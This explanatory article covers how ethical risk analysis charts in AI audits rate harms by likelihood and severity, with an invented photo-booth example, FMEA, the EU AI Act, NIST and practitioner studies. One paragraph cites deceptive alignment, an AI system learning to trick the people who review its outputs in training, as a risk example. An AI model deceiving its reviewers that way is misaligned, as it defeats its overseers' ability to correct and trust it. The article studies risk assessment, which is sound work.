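# Ethical risk analysis charts for AI audits: how the likelihood and severity of harms are estimated, and why the estimates are unreliable

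## What is an ethical risk analysis chart?

An ethical risk analysis chart is a document in an AI audit. It lists the ways a system could fail, rates each one by how likely it is and how bad it would be, and ranks them by the two ratings together. A team about to release a product has limited time and money, and the ranking helps it decide which failures to fix first, which to accept, and whether any is serious enough to stop the release.

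Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, described the chart under that name as one piece of a larger audit procedure. Most of them worked at Google, and they wrote for companies that want to examine their own systems before launch. One of their examples is an imaginary firm, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., which wants its photo booths to take the picture automatically when the customer smiles. Two rows of a chart for such a booth could look like this, with invented figures throughout:

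| Failure mode | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera does not fire for some people who are smiling | High (invented: 1 in 20 smiling customers) | Low | ? |
| Stored face images leak | Low (invented: 1 in 10,000 per booth per year) | High | ? |

Auditors can put a few hundred people in front of the booth and count how often the camera fails to fire. They can't count leaks this way, because the booth might run for years without one. The last column is harder still to fill in, because Raji and colleagues give top priority to failures that are both highly likely and dangerous, and neither failure here is both.

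### The audit around the chart

The full procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, called "artifacts".

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for, whom it could affect and which principles apply | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
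| Mapping | Find out who is building the system and how its parts fit together; begin the list of failure modes | Stakeholder map; system overview; findings from interviews with staff |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records of development, or get the missing ones written | Checklist; model cards (a model's performance and intended uses); datasheets (a dataset's origin and contents) |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Results of adversarial tests; ethical risk analysis chart |
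| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to do | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

The chart is "ethical" because, in Raji and colleagues' audit, the risk is a failure to live up to a principle that the company has publicly adopted, such as privacy or non-discrimination. Ordinary quality testing checks whether a product works. They compare this with a power plant that pollutes its surroundings but produces electricity reliably, and so would pass a reliability check.

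The booth example shows how each stage of the audit contributes to the chart. At scoping, the auditors expect little harm beyond inconvenience and the exclusion of some customers. During mapping, they identify people whose smiles the detector may miss, including autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. By the testing stage, the chart's two main entries are worse performance for underrepresented groups and a threat to privacy, since a face is biometric data. The remedies are modest. The firm could retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off until a customer switches it on, and tell customers how it stores their pictures.

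The same procedure can lead to a very different outcome for the other imagined client, who wants a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family, and a missed case may result in a child's death. Raji and colleagues say the project may stall or be cancelled. Both cases are hypothetical, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence that it catches problems in practice.

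The auditors in this scheme are employees, so they can see training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see, but they also share an interest with the people whose work they are judging, as Raji and colleagues concede. Some practitioners would not call this an audit. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues reserve that word for an independent examination on behalf of the public or another third party. They use "assessment" for work that a company does on itself or hires consultants to do as a service. By their definition, the chart is part of an assessment, and readers outside the company should not give it the weight of an independent audit.

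### Its ancestor in engineering

The chart is derived from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for finding faults in a design before they hurt anyone. Engineers list each failure mode (a specific way the design can go wrong) and its causes and effects. For the booth, one failure mode is that the camera does not take a picture. The cause may be that the training data included few faces like the customer's, and the effect is that the customer has paid for a picture and not received one.

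In the usual form of the method, the engineers then score each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Confusingly, a high detectability score means that the fault is hard to detect. The ethical risk analysis chart keeps severity and occurrence but omits detectability, which is a real drawback in the case of the booth. A customer notices at once when the camera does nothing, but a leak of face images can go on for months before the company hears of it. An FMEA would rank the leak higher because it is harder to detect.

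Raji and colleagues use the chart alongside FMEA. In their procedure, auditors begin the FMEA at the mapping stage and use it to decide what to test. They update it with the test results and finish it during reflection. Along the way they also draw up the chart, which is a simpler ranking. They rate likelihood from the failures they see in adversarial tests, and severity from earlier documents such as the social impact assessment.

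When Raji and colleagues wrote, FMEA was already common in aerospace, chemical engineering and medical devices, but to their knowledge nobody had applied it to ethical risks in production-scale AI. They therefore argued by analogy, relying on aviation, which by their figures has one commercial accident per two million flights. That low rate is the result of regulators, manufacturers and airlines working together over many years, so it is hard to say how much FMEA contributed. It is even less clear how much of its benefit would carry over to harms like exclusion or loss of privacy.

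### Likelihood, severity and the grid

Likelihood is how probable a failure or a harm is, per stated unit of exposure: per use, per person or per year. The unit matters more than it seems to. Raji and colleagues cite the aerospace standard for critical systems, a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour of use, and without the last four words that number would mean nothing. Take the invented leak figure of 1 in 10,000 per booth per year, and suppose that each booth keeps its own images and that leaks are independent of each other. With 500 booths running for five years there are 2,500 booth-years, and the chance of at least one leak is

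1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,500 ≈ 0.22.

A "low" likelihood for one booth is better than a one-in-five chance for the company. If a chart lists only "low", the reader has to guess whether the rating is for one booth or the whole company.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Raji and colleagues use the word both for one of the chart's two inputs and in "severity indication", their name for the final label of high, mid or low that comes from combining the inputs. "Priority" is a clearer name for that label.

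Auditors often combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a priority in each cell. The bands usually form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them, just as finishing places in a race don't show how far apart the runners were. "High" severity may be twice as bad as "mid" or a thousand times as bad, and the grid would look the same.

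Hasan and colleagues go further than a grid by multiplying each harm's estimated magnitude by its estimated likelihood to get an expected risk, then doing the same for the nearest alternative that uses no AI. For the booth, the obvious alternative is a button. A button works whether or not anyone smiles, so nearly all of the first row's risk comes from the smile detector. The second row's risk may still deserve attention, but it hardly changes without the AI, because a push-button booth that stored its pictures could leak them just as easily.

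### The same pairing in law and standards

The pairing of likelihood with severity predates Raji and colleagues' work, and the EU's AI Act also uses it. Under the Act, risk is a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act's definitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU's July 2026 amendments left this definition unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its *Risk levels* page that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. In practice the Act sorts systems largely by what people use them for, so a company seldom has to calculate a probability to find out which rules it must follow.

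In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023) treats risk as a composite of an event's probability and the "magnitude or degree of the consequences", and counts both good and bad consequences. That wording comes from version 1.0, which is being replaced. According to a notice on the framework's page (NIST, 2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

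The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management in general, is an exception. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and mentions likelihood and consequences only in a note about how people usually express risk. *Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice* (Sattlegger and Bharosa, 2024) quotes an older ISO definition, from 2002, of risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequences. Under the newer definition, an ethical chart has to settle whose objectives count, because a leak that does the booth company no harm may still harm its customers considerably. The audit by Raji and colleagues partly settles this by treating the company's declared principles, which include privacy, as the objective.

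The Council of Europe's HUDERIA, a 2024 method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, considers the probability of a harm along with its scale, scope and reversibility, so it requires more detail about severity than the other definitions do. The EU and NIST definitions call for a "combination" or a "composite" but do not prescribe a formula, so an organisation can satisfy either with a three-by-three grid or a long algebraic calculation.

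### When the likelihood is unknown

Each of these schemes requires a probability, and a probability can be uncertain in more than one way. A commuter who has caught the same bus for years may know that it is late one morning in ten. She still cannot say whether it will be late tomorrow, and another year of records would not help her much. This uncertainty comes from randomness and is called aleatory uncertainty. A neighbour who moved in last week does not even know how often the bus is late, but a few months at the bus stop would give him a fair estimate. His lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty.

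Now suppose the neighbour wants to buy a house because of that bus and asks whether the route will still exist in thirty years. The answer depends on city budgets, where people choose to live, and forms of transport that may not exist yet. Well-informed people would disagree about which of these to put in a model, let alone what numbers to use. This is an example of deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it.

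The smile failure is mostly like the bus example. Testing can measure how often it happens, at least for the kinds of people who take part in the tests, and which customers it then affects is a matter of chance. The leak is more like the house example. Its likelihood depends on attackers who change their methods and on what the company later decides to do with the pictures, and its severity depends partly on what strangers will be able to do with an old photograph of a face. Yet the chart gives both likelihoods in the same format. "Low" may mean that someone measured the rate and found it small, or that nobody had any idea and nothing had gone wrong so far. NIST warns against using "low" in the second sense, because being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

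A chart can also leave out a harm altogether. Sattlegger and Bharosa, who studied risk management in Dutch public bodies, argue that the classical definition of risk fits badly with new technology, whose ethical consequences may be "unknown unknowns". Raji and colleagues accept much of this. They write that risk-based assessments can be limited in capturing social and ethical stakes, and they note the criticism that governance based on risk alone failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. They propose supplementing the ratings with open "what if ...?" questions about the society the product will enter.

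The objection is strong for effects that build up slowly across a whole society, but weaker for many of the scandals people associate with AI. Sattlegger and Bharosa describe how the Dutch tax administration used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people applying for childcare benefit. Its indicators included dual nationality and "foreign-sounding names", and families faced false accusations of fraud and demands for repayment. Discrimination by origin was already a well-known harm, so a chart could easily have had a row for it. Whether anyone writes such a row depends a lot on who takes part, which is why Raji and colleagues want independent domain experts and members of marginalised groups in the ethical review at the first stage.

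## How is a chart built, step by step?

To build a chart, auditors state the principles at stake, list the failure modes and name the people each failure would affect. They choose a unit of exposure, define the rating bands and gather evidence. Then they rate each row, rank the rows, fix what they can and rate again. Raji and colleagues spread most of this work over the five stages of their audit. They explain the rating in two short paragraphs, basing likelihood on adversarial tests and severity on the social impact assessment and interviews.

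Raji and colleagues don't say where "high" begins, what period a likelihood covers, or how to combine the likelihood and severity ratings into one priority, except that a failure that is both likely and dangerous gets top priority. Each audit team has to decide these points for itself, and its choices can change how the failures rank.

### Finding the rows

In Raji and colleagues' example, the consultancy that builds the smile detector has five principles covering transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. A missed smile falls under fairness and a leak under privacy. If a principle has no row, the auditors should ask whether they have overlooked something. The detector's model card, for instance, warns that people might mistake smiling for positive feeling. A shopping centre might want the booth's data to measure how happy its visitors are, and an auditor could add a row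 for that use.

Checklists help at this stage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) traces failures to data, models, tools and operating environments, human and organisational processes, attackers, and governance. AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, add failures of planning and action, and groups of agents add failures of communication. Vyhmeister and Castane (2024) list 11 families of ethical failure, including privacy, bias and loss of human oversight, in *TAI-PRM*, a risk framework they used in a European project with manufacturers. They also classify causes as physical, social, data, interface or algorithmic. A booth could miss a smile because its lens is scratched, its training data has too few older faces, or the customer misunderstood an on-screen instruction. Each cause needs a different repair, so it belongs in the row too.

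The auditors then name the people affected. ORCAA, an auditing firm headed by Cathy O'Neil, writes each harm as a sentence that begins "It would be a problem if" and names a particular group. For the booth, one might be "It would be a problem if customers over 65 paid and got no picture." Another might concern parents whose child's picture ends up online. Testers can see from these sentences which groups to count separately.

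### Choosing the unit and the bands

For a missed smile, the obvious unit is one photo of a smiling customer. A leak can happen at any time while the company keeps the pictures, so its likelihood needs a period as well. Suppose that the likelihood bands are low (under 1%), mid (1 to 10%) and high (over 10%), and that the leak figure of 1 in 10,000 per booth per year is the security staff's guess. All of these figures are invented. If leaks are independent, as before, the same guess can fall into any of the three bands:

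| Unit of exposure | Chance of at least one leak (invented) | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One booth for one year | 0.01% | Low |
| 500 booths for one year | 4.9% | Mid |
| 500 booths for five years | 22% | High |

The right unit depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to install 500 booths should consider the risk from all 500 over the years it expects to run them. A customer deciding whether to step inside would want to know the chance that their own picture leaks.

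Severity also needs bands, which can be defined in words. In the invented example, "low" is an annoyance that ends the same day, "mid" is a loss that takes money or effort to put right, and "high" is a harm that the person cannot undo. The team should write down all the bands, for both likelihood and severity, before it sees any results. Otherwise, a manager who learns that the miss rate is 11% may start the "high" likelihood band at 12% to avoid a "high" rating.

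### Gathering evidence and rating

In adversarial testing, auditors choose inputs that they expect to cause failures. Raji and colleagues describe this kind of testing as "non-statistical", and part of its purpose is to find failures that are rare but severe. It is a good way to find out how the detector fails, but because the photos are deliberately difficult, it doesn't measure how often the detector fails for ordinary customers. The rule for likelihood therefore needs results from a second kind of test.

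Suppose the auditors also collect 1,000 photos of smiling people who resemble the booth's expected customers, and the detector misses 60 of the smiles, or 6%, which rates as mid. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Of the 1,000 photos, 100 show people over 65, and the detector misses 15 of those smiles, or 15%, which rates as high. It misses 45 of the other 900, or 5%.

These figures describe the same detector and differ only in their denominator. The overall rate also depends on where the company puts its booths. At a seaside resort where 60% of customers are over 65, the same detector would miss 11% of smiles, and the rating for customers as a whole would rise to high. Fifteen misses is a small count, so another hundred photos could give a noticeably different rate.

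There is no such evidence for the leak. The security staff rate its likelihood "low" because nothing has leaked so far and they can't think of an easy way in. The leak's severity is high because people can change a stolen password but not their face.

To rank the rows, the team needs a rule for combining the two ratings. This grid is one possibility, again invented:

| | Low severity | Mid severity | High severity |
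|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Mid | High | High |
| **Mid likelihood** | Low | Mid | High |
| **Low likelihood** | Low | Low | Mid |

The finished chart would then look like this:

| Failure mode and people affected | Unit | Evidence (invented) | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed smile, all customers | One photo | 60 of 1,000 test photos | Mid | Low | Low |
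| Missed smile, customers over 65 | One photo | 15 of 100 test photos | High | Low | Mid |
| Stored face images leak, everyone photographed | One booth for one year | None; a guess | Low | High | Mid |

The missed smiles of older customers, an annoyance that the auditors measured, now have the same priority as the leak, a lasting harm whose likelihood somebody guessed. If the team had used only the overall miss rate, the leak would have ranked first. If it had rated the leak for 500 booths over five years, the leak would have been "high". A team that instead took the higher of the two ratings as the priority would give "high" to both problems, and this would still fit everything that Raji and colleagues say about ranking.

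Guesses of this kind also appear in work on much larger dangers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses the example of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to trick the people who review its outputs during training. The paper rates the severity as "catastrophic", the chance of detection as extremely low, and the occurrence as "low but non-zero". It concludes that the extreme score justifies more work on measuring and reducing the risk. That is reasonable, but nearly all of the score comes from severity and detection, since "low but non-zero" could mean one in ten thousand or one in fifty. The wording at least makes this uncertainty visible. In the booth's chart, the only warning is the word "guess" in the evidence column, which a manager who sees only the priorities will miss.

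### Fixing the failures and rating again

Raji and colleagues want the company to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. They expect the engineers to ask how good is good enough and, where a system works better for some groups than others, how close to equal the results must be. They don't give a number, but they suggest that the field could develop standards like the risk thresholds used in safety engineering.

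Colorado has tried to set such a limit for life insurance. O'Neil, Appel and Tyner-Monroe (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, describe a draft regulation that their firm, ORCAA, helped the state develop. Insurers would compare approval rates across races after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. They would have to investigate further if they found a statistically significant gap of more than five percentage points. In the invented booth example, the gap between customers over 65 and everyone else is ten points. The booth company would also have to choose a limit, but it might fairly choose a looser one, because missing a photo is far less serious than being refused life insurance.

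Suppose the company retrains the detector on more varied faces and tests it on new photos. The detector now misses 35 smiles in 1,000, including 6 of the 100 from people over 65 (both figures invented). The older customers' row drops from high likelihood to mid, and its priority drops to low. Raji and colleagues also suggest leaving the smile trigger off until a customer turns it on. Fewer people would then run into the problem, but the miss rate per photo would stay the same, so the chart would show the improvement only if it measured likelihood per customer visit.

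The leak's priority is harder to lower. A notice about how the company stores the pictures changes neither the likelihood of a leak nor the damage from one. Deleting the pictures every night would greatly reduce the damage, because a thief would get one day's pictures instead of five years' worth. But the priority would fall only if the team's definition of severity includes the number of people harmed. The likelihood is already in the lowest band, and the harm to each person whose picture leaks stays the same.

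The rating can continue after launch. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, an entry in the Australian science agency's catalogue of methods for responsible AI, places the technique in requirements engineering, testing and operation. For the booth, using it during operation would mean counting complaints and refunds, and updating the chart when the company moves into a new kind of venue.

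### The same bands in a child abuse case

This chart would work badly for Raji and colleagues' other example, the tool that screens for child abuse. Suppose the tool raises a false alarm in 0.5% of screenings (an invented figure). The photo booth's bands would rate that likelihood "low", but in 10,000 screenings, 50 families would wrongly come under suspicion. The 1% limit may be indefensible for this tool, even if it is sensible for photos.

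The rows also depend on one another. If the agency makes the tool more sensitive, it will miss fewer children in danger but flag more innocent families. Raji and colleagues treat the balance between the two errors as a question of values that no measurement can settle. It is also harder to check whether the tool is right about a family than to check whether a person in a photo is smiling, because when the agency closes a case, nobody may ever learn whether the child was safe. Raji and colleagues propose testing the model on made-up profiles of varied families, with details that correlate with race or poverty, to check whether it has learned to treat those details as signs of abuse.

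Under the invented grid, a high-severity failure can never rank below "mid" priority, however well the tests go. The agency could get it below "mid" only by making a mistake less harmful, for instance by having a social worker investigate before anyone acts on an alarm. If it can't do that, the tool will never qualify for release under the chart, which fits Raji and colleagues' expectation that such a project may stall.

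### Other versions of the chart

Some researchers have kept closer to FMEA. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes a filled-in example that treats an AI model as one step in a hospital's workflow. A wrong prediction from an unreliable model scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, for a product of 240. The product for a wrong prediction from a hardware failure is only 5, because such failures are rare and staff would almost certainly notice. The scores are judgements rather than counts, and multiplying them creates further problems.

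In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) adapted the method to fairness. They rate each failure mode and name the user groups it affects, so that a company can see which component is failing which users. Many impact assessments instead give a whole system one risk level, mainly for regulators. Li and Chignell define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, which means that people should receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claim to it. Everyone who pays for a booth photo has an equal claim to one, so a miss rate of 15% for older customers and 5% for the rest is unfair by this definition, even if the overall rate is acceptable. The definition is less helpful when people disagree about who has a claim to what, as they might over a scarce hospital bed. *FMEA-AI* also notes that the method calculates fairness risk from a probability, although testing or formal verification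 could sometimes establish with near certainty how a system distributes a good.

The Ethical Matrix starts from people instead of components. O'Neil's firm adapted it from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. Each row is a group with a stake in the system, and each column is a concern, either a hope or a fear. Auditors identify the concerns by asking representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them. They then colour a cell red for grave harm or the breach of a hard limit such as a law, yellow for lesser worries, and green where the group gets what it wants. In the booth's matrix, "my picture stays private" would probably be red for everyone photographed, and "I get a picture" would be yellow for customers over 65. The matrix would thus separate two problems that the grid ranked equally, though the missed smiles might also be red if local law banned age discrimination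 in services.

It is less clear how likelihood affects the colours. O'Neil and colleagues say they judge the severity of a risk by its likelihood, the number of people harmed and how badly those people are harmed. But they also say a cell is red if someone "could be gravely harmed", which seems to include very unlikely harms. Two auditors could interpret this differently and give the leak different colours, and a reader who saw only the colour could not tell why.

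O'Neil and colleagues' longest example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took offline in 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. They sketch a matrix with two red cells, one for toxic advice to users with eating disorders and one for the association's loss of public trust. They argue that an audit could have prevented the failure. They may be right, since bad advice to vulnerable users is an obvious risk, but they drew the matrix afterwards and imagined the stakeholders' answers, so the example is weak evidence that auditors would have seen the danger in advance. *The Algorithm Audit* proposes a different table, a "relevancy matrix", which links stakeholders' interests to measurements of the algorithm. For the booth, it would link older customers' interest in getting a picture to the miss rate for their age group.

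*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), a paper in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, proposes relying less on subjective ratings. Murphy and Matthews argue that teams tend to underestimate risks, partly because a high rating may delay a launch. They offer 64 observable factors in seven categories, such as how sensitive the data is, how complicated its handling is, and how often security incidents have occurred. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and goes up by one point for each relevant factor, up to 5. A system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable would get at least a 4 for the impact of a data exposure.

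This would make the booth's guess about the leak easier to check. An outsider can verify that every booth is connected to the internet and that three contractors can open the image store, but can't verify a rating of "low". But the number of points also depends on how finely someone has divided the list, because splitting one factor into two can raise the rating even if nothing about the booths has changed. Deciding whether a factor is "relevant", or whether a user base is large, still takes judgement. The procedure also doesn't connect two points on the scale to any particular frequency of leaks.

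The formula they suggest for the final score has an odd feature:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Control effectiveness is also rated from 1 to 5. Suppose the leak gets invented scores of 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which multiply to 12. Controls rated 1, the weakest rating, reduce the score to 9.6, and controls rated 5 reduce it to zero. A team could therefore remove a risk from the list by rating its own controls 5.

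Murphy and Matthews present their factors partly as a response to US policies that call for AI systems free from ideological bias. Those policies concern the systems' outputs, so they do little to justify a method of rating risks, but the complaint about launch pressure doesn't depend on them. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that some subjectivity will remain and that nobody has yet shown that their framework reduces incidents or improves decisions.

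### What practitioners think of the method

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about whether methods from safety engineering would help them in this work. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, with eleven researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. All had assessed several machine-learning systems for social and ethical risks, but none was an expert in safety engineering. Each interview usually lasted about an hour. In the second half, the interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and another method using the example of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed.

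The other method was system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses people want to avoid. They map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives, then ask how each control action could cause harm if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. At the booth, the company might order its servers to delete old pictures but never receive confirmation of the deletion. STPA could reveal this gap, but it doesn't estimate likelihoods, so it would help with a chart's rows but not its ratings.

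The interviews suggest that companies had little agreed procedure. Some participants defined ethical risk as harm to users or society, and others as a breach of company principles or human rights. Participants from four of the six companies reported formal ethics reviews, but one engineer described the tests for such risks as "bespoke for every project". Product teams earned credit for launching products, and several participants said their own work slowed launches.

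Participants liked the structure that both methods offered but had specific doubts about FMEA. One researcher said a large model has no neat parts to list because its functions are spread throughout the network. Others asked whether "effect" should count losses to the company, the users or society. Many worried about systems with no single use, such as large language models. Scoring was also difficult. One research scientist said of future harms that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". On the booth's invented bands, that range runs from the top of "mid" to near certainty.

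These are first impressions after a very short introduction, from people who mostly worked for large technology companies and lived in North America. The researchers were not neutral about the idea either, since one of them, Andrew Smart, was also a lead author of Raji and colleagues' framework. Rismani and colleagues mention an earlier, less favourable set of eight interviews by Martelaro and colleagues, which concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. The scoring is also easy to get wrong. Even Rismani and colleagues' own summary of FMEA reverses the usual detection scale by giving 10 to the faults most likely to be detected. Anyone who followed it would rank an obvious fault above an equally severe and frequent one that nobody could see.

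Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then tried both methods on text-to-image models used by artists. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released such models. The lead author carried out three analyses with each method, covering how training data is prepared, how the model is combined with other models in a product, and how artists use it. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews, and colleagues commented on the drafts. With these methods, the team found social and ethical failures as well as technical ones, even though they had little detailed information about the model itself.

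That is better evidence than the interviews, because someone carried out an analysis. But the analysis was partial and done mainly by one analyst. There was also no comparison group that brainstormed for the same number of hours, so we can't tell how much the methods added. The team also warns that results can differ drastically with the scope of the analysis. In the booth example, too, an auditor who examined only the smile detector would find the missed smiles but leave the leak off the chart, because the detector doesn't store the pictures.

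## How is severity rated, and do different teams agree?

The booth's severity bands run from a brief annoyance to a harm the person cannot undo, so they mostly measure how hard a harm is to reverse. They don't reflect its scale, so a leak of one picture and a leak of a million both rate "high". They also don't reflect who the victims are. Most customers might not mind the leak of a silly photo, but a picture with a date and a place on it could endanger someone hiding from a violent former partner.

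A severity rating has to combine at least four facts in one word: how grave the harm is for each person, how many people it reaches, whether they can recover from it, and who they are. Published scales combine these facts differently, and the choice of scale can change a chart's ranking.

### What published scales measure

According to Shift's *Pillar 2*, companies following the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights should judge the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". It adds that a small firm can have severe impacts. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* entry defines scale as the gravity of the impact, scope as the number of people who are or could be affected, and irremediability as how hard it would be to restore those people's previous enjoyment of the right. Any one of the three can make an impact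 severe.

Suppose an auditor scores each of these from 1 to 5, with all figures invented:

| Harm | Gravity | Number of people | Hard to reverse | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One booth leaks 40 pictures | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Booths miss 300,000 smiles in a year | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.3 | 5 |

Averaging makes both harms look moderate, while the "any one" rule makes both look severe, even though one is a lasting loss for a few people and the other is a brief nuisance for very many. An auditor could object that a missed photo doesn't belong on this scale because it isn't a human rights impact. That objection is less clearly right for customers over 65, because the detector fails them three times as often as everyone else.

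Other schemes count the number of people affected under likelihood instead of severity. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes a method for the rights assessment that the Act provides for when public bodies and some companies use high-risk systems. It bases severity on the gravity of the harm to a right and the effort needed to overcome and reverse it, and counts the people affected under likelihood, as "exposure". The booth company's plan to delete its pictures every night would therefore make a leak less severe under the UN definition, because it would reach fewer people, but less likely under Mantelero's method. An auditor who took severity from the UN and likelihood from Mantelero would count the same people twice, and one who did the reverse would leave them out.

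Under both schemes, people can also disagree about what a person can recover from. When the EU considers adding a type of system to its high-risk list, the AI Act doesn't allow any harm to health, safety or fundamental rights to be treated as easily reversible. Mantelero finds this too rigid. He points out that if a companion robot in a classroom uses discriminatory language, the teacher can step in and repair much of the damage.

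*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) borrows a third arrangement from disaster planning, which splits risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (the people and things it could reach) and vulnerability (how easily it would hurt them). A recommender system on a huge platform may be risky mainly because of exposure, and a robot that cares for elderly people mainly because of vulnerability. The split also helps a team find remedies. Deleting the booth's pictures every night would reduce exposure. Storing them without the time and place would make the customers less vulnerable, even if just as many pictures leaked.

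A widely used framework for classifying AI harms, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, does not rate severity. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes how the framework sorts harms into tangible ones, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible ones, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread for later work. In their version for AI incidents, a scraped knee and a death both count as physical harm.

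The distinction between tangible and intangible harms is still useful because it helps predict where people will disagree. After annotating about 100 incidents, Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, and others might say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. A booth customer who pays and gets no picture suffers a tangible harm, the loss of a few pounds, while the harm from the leak is mostly intangible. Auditors can therefore expect to agree most easily about the lost payment, which is the least important row in the chart.

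MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity to CSET's categories. A language model reads reports of each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". In the version of the data used in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), each incident has 30 severity ratings, because the model rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. These ratings give far more detail than a single "high", but *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes that they don't show which groups suffered the harm. MIT also warns that a scale for single incidents misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs. For example, one smile missed by the booth does negligible harm, but a pattern of failing older customers may do more.

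### One failure, many outcomes

Even a perfect definition would leave a problem, because the same failure can end in many ways. Suppose that 90 leaks in 100 come to nothing much, 9 lead to strangers posting the pictures online, and 1 lets criminals find or impersonate the people in them. The sums below stand for the total harm to customers, and they are invented too:

| What follows the leak | Chance | Harm to customers |
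|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the pictures | 90% | £10,000 |
| Strangers post them online | 9% | £500,000 |
| Criminals use them | 1% | £20 million |

A leak most often costs £10,000 and at worst £20 million. The average is £254,000, nearly four fifths of which comes from the 1% chance of a £20 million leak. Three auditors who accepted every figure in this table could still give three different severity ratings if one rated the most common cost, another the average and the third the worst. A team that gives each row of its chart a single severity rating should at least state whether the rating describes the typical case, the average or the worst case the team thinks credible.

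A team can also have each rater divide 100 percentage points among the severity levels instead of choosing one. This works only if the raters can name the possible outcomes. Zanotti and colleagues argue that with general-purpose AI systems they often can't, because nobody can list all the uses in advance or identify the people those uses would affect. A photo booth is a much narrower product, but raters would face a similar problem with a stolen collection of its face photos, because the possible uses depend on what software exists when somebody opens the files.

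### The objection from rights

Giving a leak a monetary value allows it to be compared with a missed smile, and some people think the two shouldn't be compared. Suppose the booths miss 300,000 smiles a year at £5 each, for a total of £1.5 million. With 500 booths and the earlier guess of 1 leak per 10,000 booths per year, the company expects 0.05 leaks a year, which at £254,000 each comes to £12,700. The total for missed smiles is over a hundred times larger. A company that followed these totals would spend nearly all its effort on missed smiles, even though none of them cost a customer more than the price of a photo.

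Mantelero objects to the part of this reasoning that combines effects on different rights into one score. Social scientists could build such an index, he says, but the law considers each right independently. A credit-scoring system that discriminates is still unacceptable even if it protects personal data well. Likewise, excellent protection of the booth's pictures would not excuse its failure to photograph older customers. Mantelero would rate each right separately and show the ratings on a radial graph, with no total.

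Within each right, he still combines likelihood with severity, so a grave violation gets a lower rating if it is improbable. He also accepts that rights can conflict. A legal balancing test may then allow a serious impact on one right because a competing interest prevails, but only after the assessors have rated the impact on each right separately. This lets a reader see who made the trade-off and why.

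In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to summing harms and benefits over a population, because small gains to many people can outweigh a large risk to one. He presumes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to the person's advantage. Road traffic might qualify, since most people endangered by cars also benefit from roads.

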